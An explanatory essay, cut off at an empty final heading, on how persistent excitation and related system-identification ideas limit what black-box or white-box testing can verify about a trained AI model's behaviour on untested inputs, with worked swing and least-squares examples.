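# Persistent excitation and how far testing can verify a learned model's behaviour

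## Treating a trained model as a system to be identified

In system identification, a branch of control engineering, engineers use records of a system's inputs and outputs to work out the rule that governs it. They have applied this method to helicopters and power converters, usually to control them. A developer can treat a trained AI model the same way, by feeding it inputs, recording the outputs, and trying to work out how it will behave on untested inputs.

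A dynamical system is anything whose condition changes over time according to some rule. For a child's swing, the state is the angle of the ropes and the speed of the seat, because anyone who knows both can predict the swing's response to later pushes without knowing its earlier motion. The input is the push. The output is what an observer measures, perhaps only the angle, read from a shaky video. Noise includes gusts, the child's wriggling and mistakes in reading the video. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the general case as two equations. The next state is $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t)$, where $s$ is the state, $a$ the input (an agent's action) and $w$ the noise in the motion. The output is $o_t = q(s_t, v_t)$, where $v$ is the noise in the measurement. Identification means estimating $f$, and $q$ too if necessary, from recorded runs.

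A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed. For the parent pushing the swing, it might be "push just as the seat starts to move away". Formally, a policy maps the history $h_t$ of observations and actions, together with a task $g$, to a probability for each possible action, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$. A world model is an agent's learned predictor of what its environment will do next, given the history and an action, $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$. The parent also has a world model, which predicts the swing's motion well enough for the parent to know when to step back.

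A language model fits the same scheme, though less closely. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) defines the state as the whole sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) so far. At each step, either the user adds a token, which is the input, or the model samples one from its predicted distribution and appends it. The output is the most recent stretch of tokens, and the randomness comes from the sampling. Unlike the swing's state, which is always two numbers, this state grows with every token, so the system never returns to an earlier state within a single run. The framing is no longer unusual, and *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews work that analyses language models in state-space terms.

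The same network can also be both a policy and a world model. Zhu points out that if a training sequence alternates observations and actions, next-token prediction teaches the network a policy where the next tokens are an action and a world model where they are an observation. Zhu also warns that a network can produce plausible continuations without accurately predicting what follows an unfamiliar action, which matters for testing.

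### Why holding the weights does not settle the matter

An obvious objection is that the developer of a neural network has nothing left to identify. The developer can read every parameter exactly, whereas the owner of a swing has to estimate its friction.

The weights determine the model's output probabilities for any one input, and the developer finds them by running the model on that input, which is a test. A claim about a whole class of inputs needs either a run on every member or a description of the model's behaviour that is much shorter than the model itself. Running every member is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{500}$ different prompts of 100 tokens. For the swing, Newton's laws supply the short description, because each parameter has a known physical meaning and anyone who has the parameters can derive the motion for every push. Nobody has a comparable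 way to derive a large network's behaviour from its weights. That behaviour also depends on the users, web pages and tools the model will interact with, which the weights don't include.

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI had the weights, the training data and its own evaluations, but its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that no sharp drop in a test score or jump in a training metric revealed this harmless habit. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* gives figures from that investigation. A "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, because a reward signal had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. Nerdy responses therefore averaged roughly 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. A test set that sampled the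 settings in proportion to their use would have drawn only one probe in forty from the Nerdy setting, and it would have detected the habit only if the evaluation counted goblin mentions.

Another way to get the short description would be to read the rule off the network's internals. Anthropic's interpretability team pursued full understanding of network mechanisms for years, but Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that over the past year the team shifted substantially toward work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in Nanda, Engels and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata dissents in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, offering the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons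 in models of up to trillions of parameters. If that is right, it helps a good deal, but knowing what each neuron responds to still falls short of predicting what the network will do forty turns into a conversation with an angry customer.

It matters how much of the model a tester can access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester can send queries and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability of each output token. White-box access adds full access to activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune the model with any training objective. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) also counts the training data as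 part of white-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate category, "outside-the-box". The developer normally has white-box access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, third parties often have only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

Deeper access to a model mostly removes measurement noise. A tester who sees token probabilities can read off how likely a given answer is, while a black-box tester has to estimate it by sampling the same prompt many times. Neither learns anything directly about prompts they haven't tested. Charnock and colleagues write that in black-box testing, sampling alone cannot efficiently cover the input space. A developer who tests by running prompts has the same coverage problem, even with less noisy measurements.

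### Policy, world model and closed loop

Identifying "the agent" could mean identifying any of three things, and a test that suits one may be useless for another.

The policy is the most accessible. The tester writes a history, submits it, and records what the agent does.

An agent's world model is what it expects to happen, and a tester sees it only through the agent's choices. It helps to know the world model separately from the goal, because an agent with the same expectations and a different goal would act differently. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that one can also recover the world model from the policy and the goals, provided that the agent performs close enough to the optimum on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals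 in an environment whose state is fully visible.

A tester also has to consider the closed loop, in which the agent and its environment run together and each affects the other. Errors too small to notice in any single action can build up over many actions, and the result depends on both the agent and the environment. Zhu describes the equivalent problem for policies trained on demonstrations. The training histories came from somebody else's actions, but in use the policy meets histories that its own actions produced, and small errors can carry it into situations that the training data barely covered. Even with a perfect record of the agent's response to a thousand fixed histories, a tester still has to find out which histories will occur.

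For any of the three, identification is a larger job than verification. To identify a system is to learn the whole rule well enough to predict the response to any input. To verify it is to establish that one stated property holds, within a stated error, over a stated set of inputs, which may require knowing far less than the whole rule. For instance, one might verify that the seat stays below one metre, give or take five centimetres, for any series of ten pushes below a certain force. Verification can also expose errors in an identified model that looked accurate on average, if those errors occur in the cases the property covers.

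### What the probes have covered

To say precisely what a set of tests has covered, one needs a model of the system with some unknown numbers in it. Mania, Jordan and Recht (2020), in *Active Learning for Nonlinear System Identification with Guarantees*, use

$$x_{t+1} = A\,\phi(x_t, u_t) + w_t.$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ the input and $w$ the noise. The feature map $\phi$ turns the situation into a vector of numbers, the features, and the unknown matrix $A$ determines how much each feature contributes to the next state. One of their examples is a pendulum, which will do for the swing. Its features are the speed, the sine of the angle, and the push, and over a short time step

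$$\text{change in speed} = a_1 \cdot \text{speed} + a_2 \cdot \sin(\text{angle}) + a_3 \cdot \text{push} + \text{noise}.$$

The equation is linear in the unknowns $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, which is all the method requires, even though the motion is not linear in the angle. Many other systems can be written in this form, including every linear system whose state is visible and systems that switch between linear rules at known boundaries. For a trained model, we would replace the next state with the next response and let $\phi$ act on the whole history. Mania and colleagues assume that $\phi$ is known. We can get it from physics for a pendulum, but we have no such source for a language model, and this gap needs careful attention.

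Least squares is the standard way to estimate $A$: choose the matrix that makes the sum of squared prediction errors, $\sum_t \lVert A\phi_t - x_{t+1} \rVert^2$, as small as possible, where $\phi_t$ is the feature vector of probe $t$. The solution is

$$\hat{A} = \Big(\sum_t x_{t+1}\phi_t^\top\Big) M^{-1}, \qquad M = \sum_t \phi_t \phi_t^\top.$$

The information matrix $M$ depends only on the probes' features, so a tester can compute it before running the probes if those features are known in advance. For any unit vector $v$, $v^\top M v = \sum_t (v^\top \phi_t)^2$ sums the squared components of the probes' feature vectors along $v$, which engineers call the energy in that direction. The smallest eigenvalue of $M$ is the energy in the direction that the probes covered least.

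This is easy to picture in two dimensions. If the tester already knows the effect of gravity and subtracts it, two unknowns remain, friction ($a_1$) and the effect of a push ($a_3$). Each probe can then be drawn as an arrow, with speed on the horizontal axis and push on the vertical axis. Four probes at $(\pm 2, \pm 0.1)$, one for each combination of signs, combine a fast swing with weak pushes, so the arrows are almost horizontal. The information matrix has 16 and 0.04 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The typical error of the estimate along each axis is the size of the noise divided by the square root of the energy along that axis, which gives a quarter of the noise for friction and five times the noise for the push. The region of plausible answers is an ellipse twenty times as tall as it is wide.

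Now suppose instead that the parent always pushes exactly in proportion to the speed, so that the probes are $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Speed has varied plenty and so has the push. A checklist with one box per feature would show both ticked. But every arrow lies on the same diagonal line, and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 6 \\ 6 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 12 and 0. It has no inverse, so the formula for $\hat{A}$ breaks down. The probes determine the sum $a_1 + a_3$ and leave the split between the two completely open. If the true values are −0.1 and 0.5, then any other pair that adds up to 0.4 fits just as well:

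| Friction $a_1$, push $a_3$ | Change in speed at (2, 2), tested | Change in speed at (1, −1), untested |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1, 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| −0.6, 1.0 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| 0.4, 0 | 0.8 | +0.4 |

The three rules agree on every probe but disagree about a push against the motion, even about whether it slows the swing down. A million more probes on the diagonal would leave the zero eigenvalue at zero. Someone who knows physics can rule out the last row, since friction does not add speed, but that knowledge comes from outside the test. These data are still enough to verify how the swing responds when the push matches the speed, because all the rules that fit the data give the same answer there. To identify the full rule, control engineers require inputs that keep varying in every direction, a condition they call persistent excitation.

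A developer about to release a model may have a very long record of good responses, but the record's length doesn't show whether it covers all the directions that matter. Several different rules may fit the record perfectly and still give different outputs for an input that a user will type next month. What can the developer claim about behaviour that depends on a direction the tests never probed?

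## Persistent excitation and the conditions it is confused with

From the tests alone, nothing. Persistent excitation is the condition that rules such directions out. Borghesi, Baroncini and colleagues (2025), in *On Sufficient Richness for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, state it for a sequence of feature vectors $w_0, w_1, w_2, \dots$, which control engineers call regressors. The sequence is persistently exciting if there are positive constants $\alpha$ and $T$ such that

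$$\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+T} w_\tau w_\tau^\top \;\ge\; \alpha I \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The sum is the information matrix for the window from probe $t$ to probe $t+T$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The inequality means that its smallest eigenvalue is at least $\alpha$ in every window, so the probes in each window have at least $\alpha$ of energy in every direction. $T$ sets how long an engineer may have to wait for the probes to cover every direction.

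The word "persistent" refers to the requirement "for every $t$". Suppose the parent at the swing spends the first minute trying many combinations of speed and push, and from then on always pushes in proportion to the speed. Because of that first minute, the information matrix of the whole record stays invertible, but the matrix for every later window has a zero eigenvalue. If the hinges rust over the winter, the new data will show that the sum of friction and push effect has changed, without showing which of the two changed. Under persistent excitation, the parent could estimate both again from any recent window. A developer who tests a model thoroughly at launch, then updates it every month and reruns only a small fixed suite, has the same problem.

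Excitation that never stops can still fail the persistent excitation condition if it fades. If the component in one direction shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, its total energy grows without limit, but its energy in a window of fixed length goes to zero. Least squares would still converge to the parameters of a fixed system, though more and more slowly, and it could not track a system that drifts.

### What the condition guarantees

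Many adaptive systems correct their estimate after every reading instead of solving for it once at the end. A standard rule is

$$\hat\theta_{t+1} = \hat\theta_t + \gamma\,\frac{w_t\,(y_t - w_t^\top \hat\theta_t)}{c + \lVert w_t\rVert^2},$$

where $y_t$ is the output, $\gamma$ the step size and $c$ a small positive constant. The bracket is the prediction error, and the rule shifts the estimate along $w_t$ to reduce it. Without noise, each step shrinks the part of the parameter error that lies along $w_t$ and leaves the perpendicular part exactly as it was.

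Suppose the feature vectors alternate between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and each step halves the error along its own axis. After twenty steps, both errors are about a thousandth of their starting size. If every feature vector is $(1,0)$, the error along the second axis never changes. Persistent excitation ensures that the whole error shrinks by at least some fixed factor over every window, which is exponential convergence. The convergence is uniform, meaning that the factor doesn't depend on when the engineer starts. Borghesi and colleagues describe persistent excitation as necessary and sufficient for uniform exponential convergence in several adaptive, identification and learning schemes. With noise, the estimate fluctuates around the true value at a distance that depends on $\alpha$, among other things.

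### Two parameters and a constant input

Suppose an output equals $\theta_1$ times the current input plus $\theta_2$ times the previous one:

$$y_t = \theta_1 u_t + \theta_2 u_{t-1}, \qquad w_t = (u_t,\, u_{t-1}).$$

A tester holds the input at 1 and reads an output of 1 every time. The parameters $(2, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$ both fit, since $2 - 1 = 1$ and $0 + 1 = 1$. An input that alternates between 1 and −1 would distinguish them, because when the current input is 1 and the previous one was −1, $(2, -1)$ predicts $2 + 1 = 3$ and $(0, 1)$ predicts −1.

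Under the constant input every feature vector is $(1,1)$, so $N$ readings give

$$M = N\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue $2N$ along $(1,1)$ and eigenvalue 0 along $(1,-1)$. The two candidates differ by $(2,-2)$, which lies exactly along the zero direction. The readings fix the sum $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ at 1 and leave the rest open.

The alternating input would not have determined both parameters either. Its feature vectors are all $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, so the eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is now $(1,1)$, and the readings determine only the difference $\theta_1 - \theta_2$. The tester needs feature vectors in both directions, which the repeating pattern 1, 1, −1, −1 provides. Its feature vectors cycle through $(1,-1)$, $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and any two in a row give an information matrix of $2I$, so the definition holds with $T = 1$ and $\alpha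 = 2$.

The condition also holds, barely, for an input that alternates between 1.1 and 0.9. The eigenvalues over two readings are then 4 and 0.04, so $\alpha$ is fifty times smaller. Borghesi and colleagues note that every persistently exciting signal remains so under small enough disturbances, but that some signals are much more robust than others. A disturbance of 0.1 per step could make this alternating input constant. Knowing whether an input is persistently exciting is therefore of little use to a tester who doesn't know the size of $\alpha$.

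### From excited features to a rich input

The idea of persistent excitation goes back to Åström and Bohlin's *Numerical Identification of Linear Dynamic Systems from Normal Operating Records* (September 1965). According to Gevers's *A Personal View on the Development of System Identification*, that paper already contained persistence of excitation conditions on the input, which depended on the order of the model (roughly, how much of the past the model needs). Åström and Eykhoff's *System Identification* (1970) reports that the 1965 paper called a system identifiable if the estimate is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true value as data accumulate. This requires an information matrix with no zero eigenvalue.

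The "normal operating records" in the title come from a plant doing its ordinary work. Åström and Eykhoff explain that engineers often have to experiment during normal production, using disturbances so small that they hardly affect it. This conflicts with the need for excitation, because a well-run plant stays close to one operating point.

In 1977 Anderson and several others independently proved that in adaptive control, where a controller keeps re-estimating its own parameters while it runs, the estimates converge exponentially if and only if the feature vectors are persistently exciting. Those vectors include signals from inside the feedback loop, so an engineer could not check the condition before switching the system on. Boyd and Sastry (1986), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control*, restated the condition in terms of the reference signal,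 which the system is supposed to follow and the engineer chooses. They proposed using *persistently exciting* only for vectors of internal signals, and calling a reference signal *sufficiently rich of order $N$* if it produces persistent excitation in a system with $N$ unknown parameters. The literature had used the two terms more or less interchangeably. A reference signal whose statistics stay steady over time is sufficiently rich of order $N$ exactly when its spectrum contains at least $N$ points. A constant counts as one point, at frequency zero, and a sinusoid counts as two, because it has a positive and a negative frequency.

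Their simulation has two unknown parameters, with correct values of 1.5 and −1.0. The last column gives the rate at which the controlled system approaches a new target. The intended rate is 3.

| Reference signal | Where the parameters settled | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 2, starting from (0, 0) | 0.85, −0.35 | 1.7 |
| Constant 2, starting from (−0.75, 0.75) | 1.25, −0.75 | 2.5 |
| Sinusoid, $4\sin 1.5t$ | 1.5, −1.0 | 3.0 |

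In every row the parameters add up to 0.5, which is enough for the system to hold a constant target perfectly. The constant reference determined this sum, but how it was split between the parameters depended on their starting values. An engineer would see nothing wrong with the first system until the target changed, when it would respond at little more than half the intended speed.

Boyd and Sastry remark that only very special signals fail to be rich enough. These exceptions still matter in practice because they include constant signals, which regulators are designed to maintain.

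Whether an input is rich enough depends on the system. The pattern 1, 1, −1, −1 is rich enough for the two-parameter rule, but not if the rule has a third term, $\theta_3 u_{t-2}$. Each input in the pattern is minus the one two steps earlier, so the readings determine $\theta_1 - \theta_3$ but not $\theta_1$ and $\theta_3$ separately. A tester who doesn't know how many past inputs affect the output can't tell which input is rich enough. For a stable linear system with one input and $n$ state variables, Borghesi and colleagues prove that the state is persistently exciting exactly when the vectors of $n$ successive inputs are. With $m$ inputs, those vectors must excite at least $n$ directions, and $nm$ directions always suffice. Between these bounds, the answer depends on the system the engineer is still trying to identify.

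### When only some directions are covered

A constant input in the two-parameter example is *partially* persistently exciting because it keeps covering one of the two directions. More generally, Borghesi and colleagues call a signal partially persistently exciting of degree $d'$ if some linear map onto $d'$ dimensions makes it persistently exciting. Adding more history to the feature vector doesn't necessarily raise the degree. For a constant input, the degree is 1 whether the vector contains two past inputs or a hundred.

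With partial excitation, a developer could still make sound claims about the response at the tested frequencies. Boyd and Sastry prove that if the reference has only $k < N$ spectral points, the estimate approaches a set of dimension $N - k$, consisting of all the parameter values that give the right response at those $k$ frequencies. But the estimate may keep moving through this set indefinitely while the response at those frequencies stays right.

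### Properties of the system rather than the data

A model's parameters are structurally identifiable if a perfect, noise-free experiment could determine them. If the output is $\theta_1\theta_2 u_t$, then $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are not structurally identifiable, because the readings give only their product, whatever the input. Parameter values that no experiment can separate produce the same outputs for every input, so a tester who cares only about outputs can ignore the difference. For example, swapping two hidden neurons in a network, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. A lack of excitation also leaves several parameter values that fit the data, but it matters for verification because those values may give different outputs when the input changes, as $(2,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ do.

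Controllability is also a property of the system. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can steer its state from any value to any other. If the parent can reach only one of two separate swings, no sequence of pushes will excite the other. Borghesi and colleagues accordingly require reachability (the ability to steer the state anywhere from rest) before the state of a stable linear system can be persistently exciting. Controllability does not guarantee persistent excitation, however, because a controllable swing that nobody pushes produces a record of zeros.

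### The finite-data version

Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues (2005), in *A note on persistency of excitation*, use the same name for a related property of a finished record. They call a finite input sequence persistently exciting of order $L$ if the Hankel matrix whose columns are its stretches of $L$ consecutive inputs has full row rank. Full rank means that no fixed linear relation among $L$ consecutive inputs holds throughout the sequence. The pattern 1, 1, −1, −1 has order 2 but not order 3, because each input is the negative of the one two steps before.

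Willems and colleagues proved a theorem, now called Willems' fundamental lemma by control engineers, about controllable linear systems with $n$ state variables. If the input is persistently exciting of order $L + n$, then every stretch of behaviour of length $L$ that the system can produce is a weighted sum of recorded stretches of that length. They found it somewhat surprising that the order has to be greater than $L$. The extra $n$ is there because the state carries over information from before the stretch began.

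The data requirement can be small. For small movements, a swing is nearly linear and has two state variables, so the bound of Willems and colleagues is nine exact readings of push and angle, taken under random pushes.

An exact rank test checks only whether the rank is full, so the input that wobbles between 0.9 and 1.1 passes at order 2 just as the strong pattern does. Borghesi and colleagues point to later work that fixes this by adding a minimum energy requirement. The finite version also covers only the recorded data, whereas the classical definition covers every future window too. The phrase "persistently exciting data" in a paper may refer to either definition, and only the classical one offers any protection against drift.

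### Settling a property without identifying the system

All of this concerns learning the whole rule, but a tester often needs less. In *Data informativity*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019) worked out when data are enough to establish a particular property. They start from a class of systems that includes the true one, and take the subset that could have produced the recorded data. The data are *informative* for a property if every system in that subset has it, and otherwise nobody can infer the property from the data.

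One of their examples is tiny. An unknown linear system has two state variables and one input. It starts at $(0,0)$. An input of 1 moves it to $(1,0)$, and then an input of 0 moves it to $(0,1)$. Those two steps are the entire record. Full identification needs a data matrix of rank 3, and two steps can supply at most 2. The systems that fit are

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & a_1 \\ 1 & a_2 \end{pmatrix} x_t + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} u_t,$$

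with $a_1$ and $a_2$ completely free. Still, every one of them is controllable. The input acts directly on the first coordinate, the first coordinate passes into the second one step later, and no choice of $a_1$ and $a_2$ can undo that. So two steps prove controllability.

The same two steps of data don't determine whether the system is stable. With $a_1 = a_2 = 0$ the state reaches zero within two steps if left alone, and with $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 2$ it can double at every step. A controllable system always has some feedback rule that stabilises it, so the data prove that such a rule exists, but they aren't enough to find one, because no single rule works for every value of $a_2$. Similarly, a developer could show that a model can be made safe without knowing how to make it safe.

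Van Waarde and colleagues find that how much data is needed depends on the task. Finding a stabilising feedback rule takes less data than identifying the system, but finding the optimal rule, in the standard problem that penalises squared deviations and squared control effort, takes essentially as much. A later survey, *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2023), lists results for some thirty combinations of problem and data type, many with noisy data.

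This is the most hopeful result here for anyone testing a trained model, since release decisions usually depend on particular properties and rarely on the whole rule. But it depends heavily on the class of candidate systems, and the two-step proof works because that class contains only linear systems with two state variables. If the class also included systems that behave linearly until the state passes 10 and then ignore the input, the same data would no longer prove that the state can reach every value. For a language model, nobody has a comparably small class that is known to include the model's actual rule.

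### Good tracking with a wrong model

Without excitation, an adaptive controller can produce the right output with the wrong parameters. In the mild case, shown in Boyd and Sastry's simulation, the parameters stay constant. In the bad case, they drift while the controller tracks its target well for a long time, and then the output swings wildly for a while before calming down. Engineers call these episodes bursts.

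Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* illustrates the mechanism with a simple example. The next output is $\theta_0$ times the current output, plus a constant $a$, plus the control input. The controller uses a model that leaves out $a$. It estimates $\theta_0$ from the data and chooses the input that, according to its model, should bring the output to the target $y_0$. With $\theta_0 = 1.5$, $a = 0.9$ and $y_0 = 1$, the output settles at exactly 1, so the tracking is perfect, but the estimate settles at $\theta_0 + a/y_0 = 2.4$, which is 60 percent too high. While the output stays at 1, adding 0.9 to the coefficient has the same effect as adding a constant of 0.9, so the data can't distinguish the two.

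The wrong estimate causes no visible problem while the output is steady, but after a small disturbance the output overshoots to alternate sides of the target, and each swing is only slightly smaller than the last. Åström's linearised equations, with step size $\gamma = 0.1$ and $c = 0.1$ in the update rule, imply that the swings grow instead once $a$ exceeds about 0.95. When the swings are large enough to carry the output below zero, the effect of $a$ on the updates changes sign along with the output and largely cancels. The updates then pull the estimate back towards its true value of 1.5, because the large swings supply the excitation that was missing. The swings die away, the output becomes steady, and the estimate starts climbing towards its wrong value again.

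Noise can produce bursts too. Åström shows that if sensor noise enters the parameters through the adaptation, the output can have a fat-tailed distribution, with infinite variance when the parameter noise is strong enough. A risk estimate based on a calm stretch of the record would be badly wrong.

In *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, Anderson (1985) tied bursting to missing excitation and showed that several widely used identification algorithms can burst. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) analysed a slow instability that appears as parameter drift and has no counterpart in feedback systems with fixed parameters. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) wrote that practitioners were right to distrust adaptive control, because several of its methods had defects that were not apparent at first.

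A language model with frozen weights can't burst in this way, because the mechanism needs an estimate that keeps changing inside the feedback loop. An agent that updates its world model during use has such an estimate. With frozen weights, the wrong model is the tester's own model of how the language model behaves. No burst will correct it, so it can stay wrong until a user supplies the input that the tests left out.

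## How excitation bounds what a test can verify

The tester's prediction for an untested input may still be accurate if the input's feature vector is a combination of vectors that the tests covered. The prediction's accuracy depends on the noise and on the information matrix $M$.

### From noise to an error bound

The responses follow $x_{t+1} = A\phi_t + w_t$, and the least-squares estimate is $\hat A = (\sum_t x_{t+1}\phi_t^\top)M^{-1}$. Put the first formula into the second. The terms containing $A$ add up to $AMM^{-1} = A$, and what remains is the error:

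$$\hat A - A = \Big(\sum_t w_t\phi_t^\top\Big)M^{-1}.$$

All of it comes from noise. For an input with feature vector $u$, the prediction is off by $(\hat A - A)u$. Writing $M^{-1}$ as the product of two copies of its square root gives

$$(\hat A - A)u = \Big(\sum_t w_t\phi_t^\top M^{-1/2}\Big)\Big(M^{-1/2}u\Big).$$

The second bracket is a vector of length $\sqrt{u^\top M^{-1}u}$. The first bracket is the noise after a rescaling that gives the tests one unit of energy in every direction, so its size hardly depends on which probes the tester chose. If $\mu$ is an upper limit on that size, then

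$$\lVert(\hat A - A)u\rVert \;\le\; \mu\,\sqrt{u^\top M^{-1}u}.$$

Statisticians call $u^\top M^{-1}u$ the leverage of the input $u$. It is high where the tests give little information and, like $M$, doesn't depend on the responses.

Mania and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound holds for all directions at once and after every probe from the time $M$ becomes invertible. Their noise factor is

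$$\mu = C\,b\,\sqrt{d + k\log\frac{B^2 j}{\lambda} + \log\frac{\pi^2 j^2}{6\delta}},$$

where $j$ is the number of probes so far, $k$ the number of features, $d$ the number of outputs, $b$ the largest possible noise, $B$ the greatest length of a feature vector, $\lambda$ a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ at the start, and $C$ a constant. This factor grows extremely slowly with $j$. Under persistent excitation, meanwhile, each window of probes adds at least $\alpha$ of energy in every direction. After $m$ windows no unit vector has a leverage above $1/(m\alpha)$, and no prediction for one is off by more than $\mu/\sqrt{m\alpha}$. A hundred times as many windows cut the error to about a tenth.

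For Gaussian noise and probes fixed in advance, classical statistics gives $\mu$ exactly. With three features, one output and 95 percent confidence, it is 2.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) points out that this value is not valid when the probes are not fixed in advance. In most real testing they are not, because testers look at results before deciding what to try next. Someone who recomputes the usual 95 percent interval after every probe, and stops as soon as it excludes zero, will eventually exclude zero even if zero is the true value.

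Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved a bound that allows for both habits. The tester adds a positive definite matrix $V$ to $M$, and the noise factor becomes

$$R\,\sqrt{2\log\frac{\sqrt{\det(V+M)/\det V}}{\delta}},$$

where $R$ measures the size of the noise. For a thousand probes of three features, with $V = I$ and noise of size 1, it comes to between 4 and 5. The freedom to adapt therefore costs less than a doubling of this part of the error, although adding $V$ brings in a second term that depends on how large the parameters might be. The proof also needs sub-Gaussian noise, which roughly means tails no heavier than a bell curve's. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) derives similar bounds without that restriction.

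### What an unexcited direction leaves open

Suppose that some unit vector $v$ is perpendicular to the feature vector of every probe. Pick any unit vector $b$ in the space of outputs and any number $c$, and consider the rule

$$A' = A + c\,b\,v^\top.$$

For every probe, $A'\phi_t = A\phi_t + c\,b\,(v^\top\phi_t) = A\phi_t$, so the two rules give the same responses, with the same probabilities, on every test the developer ran. On a new input $\phi$ they differ by $c\,v^\top\phi$, and $c$ can be arbitrarily large. Nothing in the data depends on $c$, so no method of analysis can choose between the rules. Any prediction for $\phi$ will be wrong by at least half of $|c\,v^\top\phi|$ under at least one of them. The swing rules that agreed whenever the push matched the speed were a family of this kind.

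Random testing can miss a direction even when the input population covers every direction. If a direction appears in one input out of a thousand, a thousand random probes all miss it with probability $0.999^{1000}$, about 37 percent. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, proves that if random probes could all miss some direction with positive probability, the worst-case expected error over all linear rules is infinite for every estimator. In all other cases, ordinary least squares has the smallest possible worst-case expected error. A better estimator therefore can't make up for missing probes without an additional assumption.

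The usual assumption is a limit on the size of the parameters. If a developer knows that the response changes by at most $S$ per unit along $v$, the untested direction adds at most $S|v^\top\phi|$ to the error. Probes in other directions cannot reduce this bound. *Spectral bandits* (2026) uses a more general version, which adds a matrix $\Lambda$ to $M$, assumes that the parameter vector $\theta$ satisfies $\sqrt{\theta^\top\Lambda\theta}\le C$, and adds $C$ to the noise factor. With $\Lambda = \lambda I$, the limit $S$ corresponds to $C = \sqrt\lambda\,S$. An untested unit direction then has leverage $1/\lambda$, so the extra term contributes $\sqrt\lambda\,S\cdot\sqrt{1/\lambda} = S$, which is the limit originally assumed.

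A language model's output probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, but this limit is too loose to help a developer show that a harmful answer has a probability below 0.001.

Limits of this kind are much more useful for claims about average error. Suppose a direction appears in a fraction $p$ of inputs, in both testing and deployment, and not knowing the model's response in that direction adds at most $L^2$ to the squared error on those inputs. All $N$ probes miss the direction with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the expected added error is at most $L^2 p(1-p)^N$, which never exceeds about $L^2/(eN)$. For a thousand probes, that is $0.00037\,L^2$. A developer can therefore truthfully report a very small average error for a model whose response in some directions is unknown.

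### A thousand probes, split two ways

Suppose three features are at right angles, and each probe has length one and lies along a single feature. The noise has a standard deviation of 1. The developer runs 900 probes along the first feature, 99 along the second and 1 along the third, so $M$ has 900, 99 and 1 on its diagonal. The standard error of a prediction is the standard deviation of the noise times the square root of the leverage, which is $1/30$ for the first feature, about $1/10$ for the second and 1 for the third.

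A user then sends an input with feature vector $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, which also has length one. Its leverage is

$$\frac{0.36}{900} + \frac{0.64}{1} = 0.6404,$$

and the standard error is 0.80. Had the developer divided the same 1,000 probes evenly, every input of length one would have a leverage of $3/1000$ and a standard error of about 0.055.

| Standard error of the prediction for | 900, 99 and 1 probes | Even split |
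|---|---|---|
| First feature alone | 0.033 | 0.055 |
| Second feature alone | 0.10 | 0.055 |
| Third feature alone | 1.0 | 0.055 |
| Deployment input (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.055 |
| Inputs drawn in the same proportions as the tests (root mean square) | 0.055 | 0.055 |

Almost all of the 0.80 comes from the single probe on the third feature. If the developer kept the lopsided proportions and ran more tests, they would need about 213,000 probes to predict this input as well as the even split does with 1,000.

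The last row of the table is worrying because the two designs do equally well on fresh inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, which is how a developer would normally check an estimate. This happens with every design, because the leverages of the probes add up to the trace of $M^{-1}M$, which is the number of features $k$, so their average is always $k/N$. A developer can't detect lopsided tests from a held-out score, however many held-out inputs they use, if those inputs are lopsided in the same way.

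The tester can't detect this problem from the fit to the test data either. The only probe along the third feature has a leverage of 1, the highest possible, so the fitted value there equals the recorded response, noise included. The fit is therefore perfect where the estimate is worst. A second probe along that feature would halve the leverage there.

### The best possible split

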